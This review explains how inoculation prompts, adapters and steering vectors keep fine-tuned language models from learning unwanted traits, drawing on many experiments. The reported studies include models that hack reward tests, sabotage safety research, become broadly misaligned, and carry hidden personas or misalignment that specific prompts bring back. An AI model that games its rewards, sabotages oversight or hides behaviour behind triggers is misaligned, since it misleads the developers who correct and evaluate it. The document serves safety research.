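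Qwen 2 is an apparent counterexample. None of the instructions made the model hard-code its answers before fine-tuning, yet several protected it from learning to do so. Wichers and colleagues point out that this model had no training in following instructions. It may have learned to follow the instruction early in fine-tuning, before its general disposition had changed much. If so, the effect is closer to overshadowing than to blocking.

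The way they measured elicitation may also have missed something. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes inoculation in terms of the probabilities of whole responses. The instruction removes part of the training signal for a response, in proportion to

log(probability with the instruction) − log(probability without it)

If an instruction raises the probability of a hard-coded solution from one in a million to one in a thousand, a developer who samples a hundred solutions will probably not see it. But the instruction has halved the loss on that solution, from 13.8 to 6.9. Comparing the loss on the training responses with and without the instruction may therefore be a better guide to the instruction's effect than sampling.

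### Inoculation in reinforcement learning

The first inoculation experiments all used fixed training examples. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested the method with reinforcement learning in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Their models learned to exploit loopholes in programming tasks, then sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Adding a system prompt during training that described exploiting loopholes as acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, although the models still learned to exploit them.

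*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that honest solutions failed. Models trained with the inoculation prompt learned to hack the tests, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny also note that a team at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

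The residual works differently in reinforcement learning. If only hacks earn a reward and the model hacks with probability p, the expected push on the logit for hacking is p(1 − p), which is about 0.05 when p is 0.05 or 0.95, and 0.25 when p is 0.5. A prompt that raises hacking from 5 to 50 percent therefore makes the first push about five times stronger. Any protection has to come from the smaller total change that remains. For the model to hack 99 percent of the time, the logit must rise by 7.5 from a starting rate of 5 percent, by 4.6 from 50 percent, and by 1.7 from 95 percent. Jose and Stastny report that once every sampled response hacks, the advantages are near zero and the model stops changing.

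Results for the hacking itself, rather than the wider misalignment, are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models used a loophole in nearly every attempt when a sentence in the prompt pointed to it, and almost never after the researchers removed that sentence. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found only partial and inconsistent protection, with average hacking rates of 23 to 45 percent across four prompts.

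Broad prompts seem to work better in reinforcement learning than on fixed data. MacDiarmid and colleagues used general statements about hacking, whereas Wichers and colleagues got their best results on code by describing the exact cheat. Alex Mallen, one of Wichers's co-authors, has suggested that this is because, in ordinary reinforcement learning, the model writes its own training samples with the instruction in place. If a well-behaved model hacks under those conditions, the instruction is probably the cause, so it already predicts whichever hack appears. Fixed examples were not written under the instruction and may contain misbehaviour that it does not predict. For example, a request to hack the tests would not account for a response that also insults the user.

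This argument fits the residual account, but nobody has tested it with the same prompts on both kinds of data. Tan and colleagues' "evil assistant" prompt shows that a broad prompt can also work on fixed data, at least when the developer wants to block a broad trait.

### A true account, or a place for the credit

Researchers disagree about why the wording matters. One explanation is that the prompt accurately describes the model's situation. A model that hacks when it believes hacking is forbidden may come to see itself as a system that breaks rules. If the prompt tells it that the developers expect hacks in a flawed training task, hacking gives it no reason to see itself that way. MacDiarmid and colleagues favour this explanation and recommend giving models an accurate understanding of their training.

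On the other reading, it does not matter whether the prompt is true or whether the model understands it. The prompt makes the behaviour more likely, and gradient descent then ties the behaviour to the prompt instead of to the model's general disposition.

Irrelevant prompts fail, which fits both readings because they neither explain the behaviour nor make it more likely. Some of Tan and colleagues' results favour the credit reading. The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" does not accurately describe a dataset about out-of-tune recorder solos, and a prompt about hating owls does not explain a love of them, but both worked. Wichers and colleagues also got good protection from a prompt that contained only an example of a hard-coded solution, with no explanation.

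Jose and Stastny tested whether a belief could have the same effect as a prompt. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix loopholes. Afterwards the model endorsed this view, even under hostile questioning. But when it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than reward hackers that had not been trained on the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models.

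The credit reading predicts this result if blocking needs a separate cue that is present in training and absent at the test, because a belief stored in the weights is still present at the test. However, Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents changed what the model said more than its underlying associations. The documents may even have strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment. If Jose and Stastny are right, we can't learn from this experiment what a deeply held belief would do.

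Another detail of the experiment favours the situational reading. All the models had system prompts with hints that made the available hacks easier to find, but only those also told that hacking was acceptable were protected from misalignment. The credit reading can explain this only if the prompt has to account for the apparent rule-breaking as well as the hack. The two readings are then hard to separate, because saying that hacking is allowed accounts for the hack without implying that the model is malicious.

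### What the method costs

A prompt can block only behaviour that it makes more likely. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions to give harmful advice often failed to produce it, perhaps because the models refused. The researchers tried ten rewordings of one prompt before settling on a request to play a "villainous and wicked advisor". Developers also need to know which behaviour to ask for, which is difficult if they haven't noticed the flaw in their data.

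Inoculating against an unwanted trait can also make a model learn less of a wanted trait that resembles it. When Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on brief, playful responses and inoculated against brevity, the model still learned to be playful. When they trained it on empathetic, playful responses and inoculated against playfulness, it learned little empathy. Playful responses tend to be empathetic too, so the instruction to be playful already produced some of the empathy in the data, which left less to learn.

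Developers can limit this loss by inoculating only the bad examples. Tan and colleagues showed this in a simple case, with half the training answers in Spanish and half in French. Only the Spanish examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, and the trained model reliably answered in French.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied a harder case in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. In their data, 95 percent of the examples showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together, and only 5 percent were clean. They inoculated the mixed examples, gave the clean ones a variety of other prompts, and repeated the clean ones until they made up a quarter of training. Averaged over six tasks, this preserved more of the wanted trait than inoculating everything, and less of the unwanted trait appeared when it wasn't requested. Repeating the clean examples without changing their prompts also helped,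 but less.

When examples were sorted wrongly, leaving the instruction off a bad one greatly increased the unwanted trait, while adding it to a clean one made little difference. This is expected if learning depends on the residual, since even a few bad examples without the instruction can supply most of the gradient. When in doubt about an example, it is therefore safer to add the instruction.

The unwanted trait can still return when someone prompts the model to show it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) found that differently worded prompts can also bring it back if they produce similar activity inside the model.

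In reinforcement learning, the instruction also changes the responses the model is trained on. If it leads the model to exploit a loophole in nearly every attempt, as in *Countdown-Code*, few honest solutions remain to be rewarded, and the model may learn less of the task. A variant called recontextualization avoids this by having the model generate responses under a prompt that asks for good behaviour, then training it on those responses under a prompt that asks for bad behaviour. Ariana Azarbal and colleagues found that this reduced exploitation of flawed rewards.

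Mallen's argument suggests that the instruction may not predict the particular hacks in these samples, because they appeared without it, and so may leave more of the error in place. The responses may also contain reasoning about breaking a rule, which a request to hack added later would not fully account for. Mallen has proposed discarding responses that are too improbable under the inoculation prompt. The model would still practise honest solutions, and the prompt could account for any hacks that remained.

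## Adapters and steering vectors that carry the unwanted behaviour

An inoculation prompt can block the learning of a behaviour only if the model will produce that behaviour on request. For other behaviours, a developer can train a separate component to produce the behaviour, keep the component attached while the rest of the model learns, and then remove it. This is closer to Kamin's procedure than prompting is, because the developer trains the component, which corresponds to cue A, in advance and chooses what it predicts.

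### Fitting a known bias first

Two groups used this idea in 2019 against shortcuts in language datasets. One standard task asks whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. In popular datasets for this task, contradictions often contain words such as "not" or "never", so a model can often guess the answer without reading the first sentence. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang, in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, first trained a "bias-only" model that could use nothing but the shortcut. They then froze it and trained the main model on the product of the two predictions:

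p(answer) ∝ p_bias(answer) × p_main(answer)

At the test they used the main model alone.

Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding logits, so the two models share one residual. Suppose the input contains "not" and the bias-only model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 and the other two answers 0.05 each, while the untrained main model gives each answer one third. If the right answer is "contradiction", the residual for that answer has size 0.1, compared with 0.67 without the bias-only model. If the right answer is "follows", the residual for that answer has size 0.95. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples that the bias-only model gets wrong.

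Clark and colleagues reported a 12-point gain on a visual question-answering test whose common answers differed from those in training. In one version of their method, the main model learned how much weight to give the bias-only model on each example, with a penalty to stop it from ignoring that model altogether. Later work added a similar control to inoculation adapters.

### Security vectors

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, applied the same principle to safety. They trained a LoRA adapter, which they called a "security vector", on 100 harmful answers for Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with safety training. They then froze the adapter, fine-tuned the model's own weights on other harmful answers, and switched the adapter off. Their explanation is the same as the one for blocking: the adapter already produces the harmful answer,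 so little error remains.

Fine-tuning changes the base model's weights, which could stop the adapter from working. To prepare for this, Zhou and colleagues also trained the adapter while training the base model on the harmful data, with several adapter steps for each model step.

The table shows how often the fine-tuned models gave answers that GPT-3.5 rated as maximally harmful, averaged over three sets of test questions.

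| Fine-tuning data | Without the adapter | With the adapter in training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful answers | 23% | 0% |
| 100 harmful answers | 47% | 0% |
| 1,000 harmful answers | 55% | 0% |
| 10 harmless examples of total obedience | 60% | 0% |
| 1,000 harmful answers and facts about 100 invented people | 54% | 0% |

The protected models could still learn other things. In the last row, the protected model reproduced every fact about the invented people in the required format, and the unprotected one reproduced 97 percent of them. The obedience data trained models to call themselves "AOA", short for Absolutely Obedient Agent. A protected model learned the name but still refused to explain how to shoplift.

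The adapter gave less protection when fine-tuning used five times the learning rate at which the adapter had been trained. Protection returned when Zhou and colleagues trained a new adapter at the higher rate. The adapter also did not prevent every effect of the harmful data. After training on 1,000 harmful answers, the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 22.2 to 19.6 without the adapter and to 20.5 with it. The remaining drop could come from something else in the data or from the amount of training.

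Their main comparison has no control with an adapter trained on something harmless. The weights might have learned to produce harmful behaviour only when an adapter, whatever its training, alters the network's activity. Removing the adapter would then hide the behaviour even if nothing had reduced the error.

### Inoculation adapters

Maxime Riché and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk included such controls in *Inoculation Adapters*. Their method has three stages:

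1. Train a LoRA adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Freeze this inoculation adapter, attach a new task adapter, and train the task adapter on data that show a wanted and an unwanted trait together.
3. Discard the inoculation adapter and keep the task adapter.

One experiment used a dataset of dangerous advice about extreme sports. Training on it causes emergent misalignment. The researchers translated the answers into French, so that French was the wanted trait and misalignment the unwanted one. They trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 ordinary conversations that another model had rewritten to be egregiously misaligned. Its training therefore included neither the sports advice nor the French translations.

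They ran nine such experiments:

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating how confident it is | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Citing academic sources | Misalignment from bad medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical terms | Misalignment from risky financial advice |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Capital letters |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
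| Qwen3 32B | Advertising products | Misalignment from extreme-sports advice |
| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Capital letters | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B, without instruction training | Capital letters | Sycophancy |

In most of these experiments, attaching the inoculation adapter lowered the loss at the start of task training, as blocking requires. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave no protection, so just disturbing the model is not enough. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait gave some protection in several experiments, but significantly less than the inoculation adapter, and it also reduced the wanted trait. Riché and colleagues suggest that the task adapter had learned both traits in a form that depended on the unrelated adapter being attached. Some of the inoculation adapter's protection may come from the same dependence.

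The last three rows of the table are cases where a prompt could not produce the unwanted trait. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word forward by 7 places, the second by 8, the third by 9, and so on, so that *oui* becomes *vcr*. Llama could not write in it when asked. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task data, 50,000 answers in encoded French, taught the model to use the cipher, though its decoded French was poor. Inoculation prompting did not prevent this. With an adapter that already supplied the cipher, the model learned to answer in plain French without reliably learning the cipher, although the task data contained no unencoded French. Residual learning predicts this, because the choice of language was the part of the data that the adapter did not explain.

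Adapters also suppressed hate speech in a model that refused to produce it on request. The sycophancy experiment with Gemma needed an extra step because Gemma had not been trained to follow instructions. An adapter trained directly on sycophantic conversations would have learned to follow instructions as well as to flatter, and might then have kept Gemma from learning either. The researchers therefore attached a temporary instruction-following adapter while they trained the inoculation adapter. Only the adapter methods reduced sycophancy in this experiment, and they reduced it only partly.

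In the six experiments where a prompt could produce the trait, inoculation adapters trained on the same user questions as the task data worked no better than those trained on unrelated conversations. A developer could therefore reuse one adapter for several tasks.

### The loss of wanted traits

On average over the nine experiments, inoculation adapters suppressed the unwanted trait more than prompting did, but they also left less of the wanted trait. One likely reason is that the frozen adapter is active on every token during training, so the task adapter learns the wanted trait alongside activity that disappears when the frozen adapter is removed.

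Riché and colleagues tried to reduce this loss with gates that turn the inoculation adapter down where it is not useful. A LoRA adapter compresses a layer's activity x into a short list of numbers, Ax, and expands it again with B. The gated version computes

B(g(x) ⊙ Ax), with g(x) = σ(Wx + b)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item, and σ keeps each gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). W and b are trainable, while A and B stay frozen. The gates start half open and learn 30 times as fast as the task adapter, so that they can settle before it has learned much. A "complementary" version also multiplies the task adapter's compressed activity by 1 − g(x). The task adapter then has less influence, and a smaller gradient, wherever the inoculation adapter is strongly active. This version therefore limits learning partly by gating and not only by removing the error.

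| Method | Suppression of the unwanted trait | Retention of the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adapter | Strongest | Lower than with prompting or preventative steering |
| Gated adapter | Stronger than preventative steering | Similar to preventative steering |
| Complementary gates | Similar to preventative steering | Similar to ordinary fine-tuning |

These are averages with wide confidence intervals, and the ranking varied widely between experiments. The choice of experiments favours adapters, because three of the nine were designed to be hard for prompting. However, in the four misalignment experiments the researchers reported the best of three versions of prompting and of preventative steering, but tested only one inoculation adapter. The results are therefore good evidence for adapters when prompts fail to produce the trait, and weaker evidence for adapters in general. Gates also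 left more of the triggers that can bring the unwanted trait back, which the next section discusses.

### Preventative steering

An activation vector can take the place of the adapter. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues, in *Persona Vectors* (2025), found directions in these activations that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy. To find one, they had a model answer the same questions with and without the trait, and took the difference between the average activations:

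v = (average with the trait) − (average without it)

Adding v to the activations of a finished model makes it show more of the trait. Preventative steering adds v only during fine-tuning:

h̃ = h + εv

where h is the layer's normal output, ε is the strength of the steering, and h̃ is what the next layer receives. The vector stays fixed while the weights train, and the developer removes it afterwards. The usual explanation is again a form of blocking: the vector supplies the trait, so the weights do not have to.

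Protection is often incomplete. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning raised the rate at which models showed a trait from 4–34 percent to 89–100 percent. Preventative steering only partly stopped this, although the models' answers stayed as coherent as before. Steering also changed how models responded to unrelated harmful requests, mostly for the better, with one exception involving a Llama model and the sycophancy trait. Each result comes from a single training run.

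### Comparing steering with prompts

Satchel Grant and colleagues compared the two methods in *Shifting the Gradient* and tested whether either works by explaining the data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 4,681 answers that gave malicious advice. In one example, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting and isolating that person. After training, the model answered 20 new questions ten times each, without the vector or prompt, and GPT-4.1 mini scored every answer for evil from 0 to 100.

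To compare the two methods fairly, Grant and colleagues matched their strengths by measuring how much each interfered with learning a harmless habit. They rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters and chose settings that let the model learn about half as much capitalisation as it would without a defence. They varied ε for steering and the number of different prompts for prompting, with one prompt drawn at random for each training example. The table shows part of the range they tried.

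| Defence during training | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| One fixed prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |
| Three prompts | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| Ten prompts | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Steering, ε = 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Steering, ε = 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Steering, ε = 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |

Both methods could nearly eliminate the evil answers, but only by also preventing most of the capitalisation. Grant and colleagues used three prompts and ε = 2 for their main comparison. On the original data, without the capitals, the evil score was 91.7 with no defence, 33.3 with steering and 31.6 with prompts. On a milder version of the data, the scores were 34.3, 1.3 and 2.0, in the same order.

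The defence had to be relevant to the trait to work. With a random vector of the same length, the evil score was still 98 percent of its undefended level, and with a sycophancy vector it was 95 percent. Prompts with random facts gave 97 percent and neutral instructions gave 95 percent. Results for prompts that asked for sycophancy varied widely, with evil scores from 12.1 to 84.0. So a model does not tie evil behaviour to just any cue that accompanies the training data.

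But some of what the models learned depended on context. When Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt between training and testing, the evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8 for the steered model and from 31.6 to 1.2 for the prompted one. The undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points.

The results differed on other models. With settings matched in the same way, prompts protected much better than steering on Llama 3.1 8B (0.9 against 55.8) and Qwen3 4B (2.2 against 42.2). Prompts and steering protected about equally well on Qwen2.5 14B (64.1 against 62.5).

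### Opposite effects on the loss

If a defence works by blocking, it should lower the loss on the malicious answers before any training. Grant and colleagues measured this directly.

| Added to the untrained model | Average loss on the malicious answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.703 |
| Evil prompts | 3.358 |
| Neutral prompts | 3.831 |
| Evil vector, ε = 2 | 3.968 |
| Random vector of the same length | 3.938 |

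The evil prompts made a typical token about 41 percent more probable, as blocking requires. The reduction in loss is small compared with the reduction in evil, but most tokens in a malicious answer are words that any answer might contain. The prompts may have removed a much larger share of the error on the few tokens that make the answer malicious, but Grant and colleagues did not measure those tokens separately.

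The evil vector made a typical token about 23 percent less probable, so at this strength it did not improve the model's predictions overall. Weaker steering lowered the loss, with a minimum at ε = 0.75. But protection kept improving as the steering grew stronger and the loss rose. The evil score fell from 63.3 at ε = 1 to 33.3 at ε = 2 and 2.8 at ε = 9. The random vector raised the loss almost as much but gave no protection, so the higher loss is not what protects the model.

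The evil vector was different in that steering with it made training on malicious answers push the model away from evil. Grant and colleagues calculated how gradient descent would change the activations if it could act on them directly, and compared that change with the evil direction. They used the cosine, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Even a consistent relationship can have a small cosine when the lists are this long. The cosine was 0.0122 without a defence, so the data pushed the model towards evil. It was close to zero, at 0.0023, with the prompts, and −0.0214 with steering.

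The loss and the gradient are mathematically linked. Because steering adds εv at every token, the chain rule gives

dL/dε = Σₜ ∇ₜL · v

where L is the total loss, ∇ₜL is its gradient with respect to the activations at token t, and the dot measures how far that gradient points along v. When more steering would lower the loss, the data call for more of the trait than the model and the vector supply together, and training adds to it. At the lowest loss, the push along v is zero. Beyond that point the vector supplies too much, and training pushes back.

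### Steering as overexpectation

This reversal resembles overexpectation, in which cues lose strength because their combined prediction exceeds the actual outcome. This is an analogy, since the "outcome" here is a level of activation that fits the data, not an event like a shock. A small calculation shows how closely it fits.

Suppose a trait level of 1 fits the data best, the model's weights contribute m, and a fixed vector contributes s. With squared-error loss, training changes m until m + s = 1.

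| Vector, s | A model without the trait (m = 0) | A model with the trait (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rises to 1 | Stays at 1 |
| 0.5 | Rises to 0.5 | Falls to 0.5 |
| 1 | Stays at 0 | Falls to 0 |
| 1.5 | Falls to −0.5 | Falls to −0.5 |

When s is 1 and m starts at 0, blocking is complete. When s and m add up to more than 1 at the start, the result is overexpectation. A frozen vector cannot lose strength, so training has to correct the whole excess by changing the weights, and that change remains after the developer removes the vector.

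The calculation predicts that steering will reduce a trait the model already has. Grant and colleagues tested this by making a model evil, then training it further on the same malicious answers. Compared with further training without a defence, steering at ε = 2 lowered the evil score by 61.0 points, and the three prompts lowered it by 0.7 points. The calculation also predicts that the trait's final level depends on the strength of the vector and not on its starting level. At every strength tested on both models, steering removed nearly as much evil from the evil model as it prevented in the original one, and the two amounts differed by at most 2.8 points.

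Strong steering should push a trait below its original level. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.7 for optimism before fine-tuning. Training on optimistic answers raised this to 88.7 without a defence, left it at 78.5 with prompts, and lowered it to 67.5 with steering. The evil experiment showed a similar change in the model's activations. After training, with no steering or prompts applied, the activations of the model trained with steering lay further from the evil direction than the original model's, while those of the model trained with prompts had moved slightly towards it.

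Prompts barely reduce existing traits because their effect depends on how strong the trait already is. A prompt to be evil can make an already evil model only slightly more evil. If the training data score 92 for evil and an already evil model scores 95 with the prompt, the formula from Wichers and colleagues predicts a change of only about −3. The steering vector, by contrast, adds the same amount whatever the model's starting point.

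Prompts had a modest effect on a model with a milder form of the trait. Its evil score began at 34.3. Further training lowered it to 30.3 without a defence, to an average of 25.5 with a single fixed prompt, and to 2.1 with steering. Single prompts reduced the trait more when the earlier training had been shorter, which would make sense if a longer-trained model already predicted the data better, so that the prompt could improve its predictions less.

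The analogy does not always predict how well steering will work. When the trait was a tendency to invent facts, strong steering reversed the gradient in Qwen2.5-7B but lowered the trait score only from 99.3 to 86.0. In Qwen3 4B, the gradient already pointed away from this trait before steering, and steering had almost no effect.

The gradient is still a useful check before training. It correctly predicted that an evil vector would protect against sycophancy but that a sycophancy vector would not protect against evil. The evil vector reduced sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector left evil at 81.4.

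### Results that the error does not explain

One simple possible explanation is that the model learns to be evil because training pushes its activations along the evil direction, and that both defences work by stopping that push. Grant and colleagues tested this by altering the gradient at every layer during one pass through the data. The table shows the resulting evil scores.

| Change to the gradient along the evil direction | No defence | Steering | Prompts |
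|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 23.6 | 1.2 |
| Always away from evil | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Always towards evil | 96.1 | 91.5 | 90.7 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 43.2 | 1.1 |

Forcing the gradient towards or away from the evil direction had a large effect, so the direction matters. Forcing it towards evil made a model evil even when its training data were harmless, though its answers became much less coherent. But in training without a defence, removing the gradient's component along this direction barely changed what was learned, so a model can learn the trait through other directions. Prompts bring this component close to zero, but that cannot be why they work, because they protected just as well when the component was removed entirely. Steering depends on the component more, but still gave considerable protection without it.

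These results do not rule out blocking by prompts, because a smaller prediction error should weaken the gradient in every direction that helps to produce the malicious tokens, and the experiment removed only one direction. The results do show that a single direction is a poor measure of how much a model has left to learn about a trait.

Prompts also change the training signal differently from steering vectors, even when the two protect the model similarly well. Grant and colleagues averaged the changes that the evil prompts made to the activations at each layer and used these averages as steering vectors. The vectors protected the model about as well as the prompts had, or better. But the gradients under the prompts were more similar to the undefended model's gradients than to the gradients under the vectors.

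The effect of the number of prompts is harder to explain by prediction error. In an experiment on sycophancy, the score was 94.1 without a defence and averaged 5.6 across nine prompts used one at a time. When each example instead received one of three prompts at random, the score was 41.1, and with five prompts it was 79.5. If protection depended only on how well the prompt explained each example, a mixture should protect about as well as its prompts do on average. The gradient at the start of training also did not distinguish the mixtures from the single prompts. Grant and colleagues suspect that protection depends on seeing the same prompt at every step.

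A fixed prompt also blocked behaviour that it did not mention. When the malicious answers were in capitals, a prompt about capitals cut the evil score to 18 percent of its undefended level. With Tan and colleagues' training recipe, the same prompt cut the score only to 79 percent, which helps to explain why their experiments found inoculation more selective.

A model that always sees the same relevant prompt may learn to produce everything in the data only in response to that prompt, including habits the prompt does not describe. This would explain why a single prompt protects better than several, and why it suppresses writing in capitals as well as evil behaviour. Fixed prompts about unrelated facts had almost no such effect, so the prompt apparently has to explain part of the data before the model associates the rest with it.

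## Whether the blocked behaviour is absent or only hidden

A model trained with an inoculation prompt may behave well without it because the prompt already accounted for the unwanted behaviour, so the model never learned it. Or the model may have learned the behaviour but tied it to the prompt, so that it appears only when the prompt, or something the model treats as similar, is present. Researchers who study conditioning face the same question about a blocked cue.

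Suppose the prompt elicits an amount s of the behaviour before training, and training adds g in every context and a further c when the prompt is present. The trained model then shows g of the behaviour without the prompt and s + g + c with it. If the model never learned the behaviour, both g and c are near zero, whereas if it tied the behaviour to the prompt, g is near zero but c is large.

A test without the prompt measures only g, so it gives the same result whether the behaviour is absent or hidden. To find c, an experimenter has to restore the prompt and also measure s by giving the same prompt to the untrained model. The second measurement is needed because a prompt that asks for bad behaviour may produce it in any model.

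### Irrelevant prompts can suppress traits too

Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke use the term conditionalization for a behaviour becoming tied to its context. Their paper, *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), defines a trait as conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, it is substantially stronger with that pattern than with varied prompts that lack it. Anything constant in the training prompts could in principle serve as the pattern, so they trained models with prompts unrelated to the data, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", and tested them with different prompts. The unrelated prompts do not help the model predict the data, so they should give no protection if inoculation works only by reducing prediction error.

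They repeated seven experiments from the two original inoculation papers.

| Training data | Suppression of traits by irrelevant prompts |
|---|---|
| Answers that combine two styles, such as French and playful | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate |
| Insecure code | Moderate |
| Reward hacking | Moderate |
| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Moderate |
| Spanish in capital letters | None; the traits spread more widely |
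| Hard-coded programming solutions | Inconclusive |

Even switching from one ordinary system prompt to another between training and testing made emergent misalignment look weaker. When Riché and Warncke replaced a fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, the wanted trait usually recovered, but the unwanted one often did too. On insecure code, the rewordings removed the protection altogether. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization accounts for part of inoculation's apparent success, and that the share varies between experiments. Most of their conditions had a single training run, so the individual results are uncertain.

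These results seem to conflict with those of Grant and colleagues, whose neutral and random prompts left 95 to 97 percent of the evil trait in place. *Shifting the Gradient* attributes the disagreement partly to the system prompt. Grant and colleagues put their inoculation prompts in the user's message and used the same system prompt in training and testing, so testing kept part of the training context. When they changed the system prompt for testing, the evil scores of models trained with irrelevant prompts about sycophancy fell by a further 51 points on average.

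This cannot be the whole explanation. Grant and colleagues also tried Tan and colleagues' method, which uses the irrelevant prompt as the only system prompt and removes it for the test, and the neutral prompts still gave no protection.

The kind of trait may matter more. Grant and colleagues trained on data that directly showed the malice they later measured. In Riché and Warncke's experiments on medical advice, code and reward hacking, the misalignment was a side effect of learning something narrower. A comment under their post suggests that conditionalization weakens such side effects first. That would reconcile many of the results, but it would not explain why French and playfulness were strongly suppressed, since the training data showed both traits directly.

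### Cues that bring misalignment back

If a model has tied a behaviour to its training context, similar contexts should bring the behaviour back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", then tested it with other system prompts. Some harmless prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", produced misaligned answers. The same prompts did not produce such answers in the original model or in one fine-tuned on secure code, so s was near zero and the misalignment came from the training.

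A second experiment used a dataset that gives GPT-4.1 a hidden Hitler persona, which appears when the user asks for answers in a particular format. When asked their name in that format, models trained without inoculation called themselves Hitler in 31 percent of answers. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without a system prompt, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1 percent of answers. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100 percent.

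The prompts "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back. The effect varied widely between training runs. With the first prompt, some models never named Hitler, while others did so 90 percent of the time. When training used a different inoculation prompt, only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

Mixing harmful training data with ordinary data can have the same problem as inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary conversation. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3 percent of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt required answers in the form of a Python string.

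Less misalignment also returned when the prompt better predicted the training data. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B give deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained GPT-4.1 on each set with the same prompt. They discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a", because a model trained on its own unfiltered answers would have almost nothing to learn. With the prompt restored, 11.6 percent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned after training on its own responses, compared with 21.6 percent after training on Qwen's. Harmless and opposite versions of the prompt brought back no misalignment in the model trained on its own responses.

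In further tests on two other models, conditional misalignment rose with the loss on the training responses. This is consistent with the residual account and suggests that what the model still has to learn can become tied to the prompt instead of generalising to every context.

Kwon and colleagues tested whether the prompts that trigger the behaviour put the model in a similar internal state to the inoculation prompt. They inoculated Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters against five kinds of harmful advice and tested them with a range of system prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the activations just before the model began to answer and calculated their cosine similarity to the average activations on the inoculated training examples. The table gives the rank correlations between the return of the behaviour and two predictors, this cosine similarity and a measure of similarity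 between the texts of the prompts.

| Behaviour and model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Similar activations therefore identify the triggers better than similar wording does, though the experiment does not show that they cause the behaviour to return. The correlations also use the total rate of bad behaviour, s + g + c, rather than the part due to training. A request for bad advice might resemble the inoculation prompt internally and also make an untrained model misbehave. The same problem affects the study's most striking figure for the 7B models, a rise in misalignment from 1.2 percent with no system prompt to 48.1 percent with the malicious one.

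Adapters leave fewer such triggers, perhaps because no prompt closely reproduces the effect of an attached adapter. In *Inoculation Adapters*, the unwanted trait came back after inoculation prompting when prompts negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure or shared its keywords. The same prompts had much weaker effects after training with a plain inoculation adapter. Gated adapters left slightly more triggers than plain ones, and complementary gates left substantially more.

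### Inside an inoculated model

In August 2026, one researcher compared both the answers and the activations of inoculated models, and gave the untrained model the same prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad medical advice in four ways that differed only in the system prompt, and trained a fifth model on correct medical advice. The table shows how often each model gave misaligned answers to 41 questions unrelated to medicine when tested without a system prompt.

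| Training data | System prompt during training | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | None | 37.4% |
| Bad advice | "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 3.6% |
| Bad advice | One of three neutral facts, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." | 14.3% |
| Bad advice | One of 2,500 paraphrases of the malicious prompt | 16.7% |
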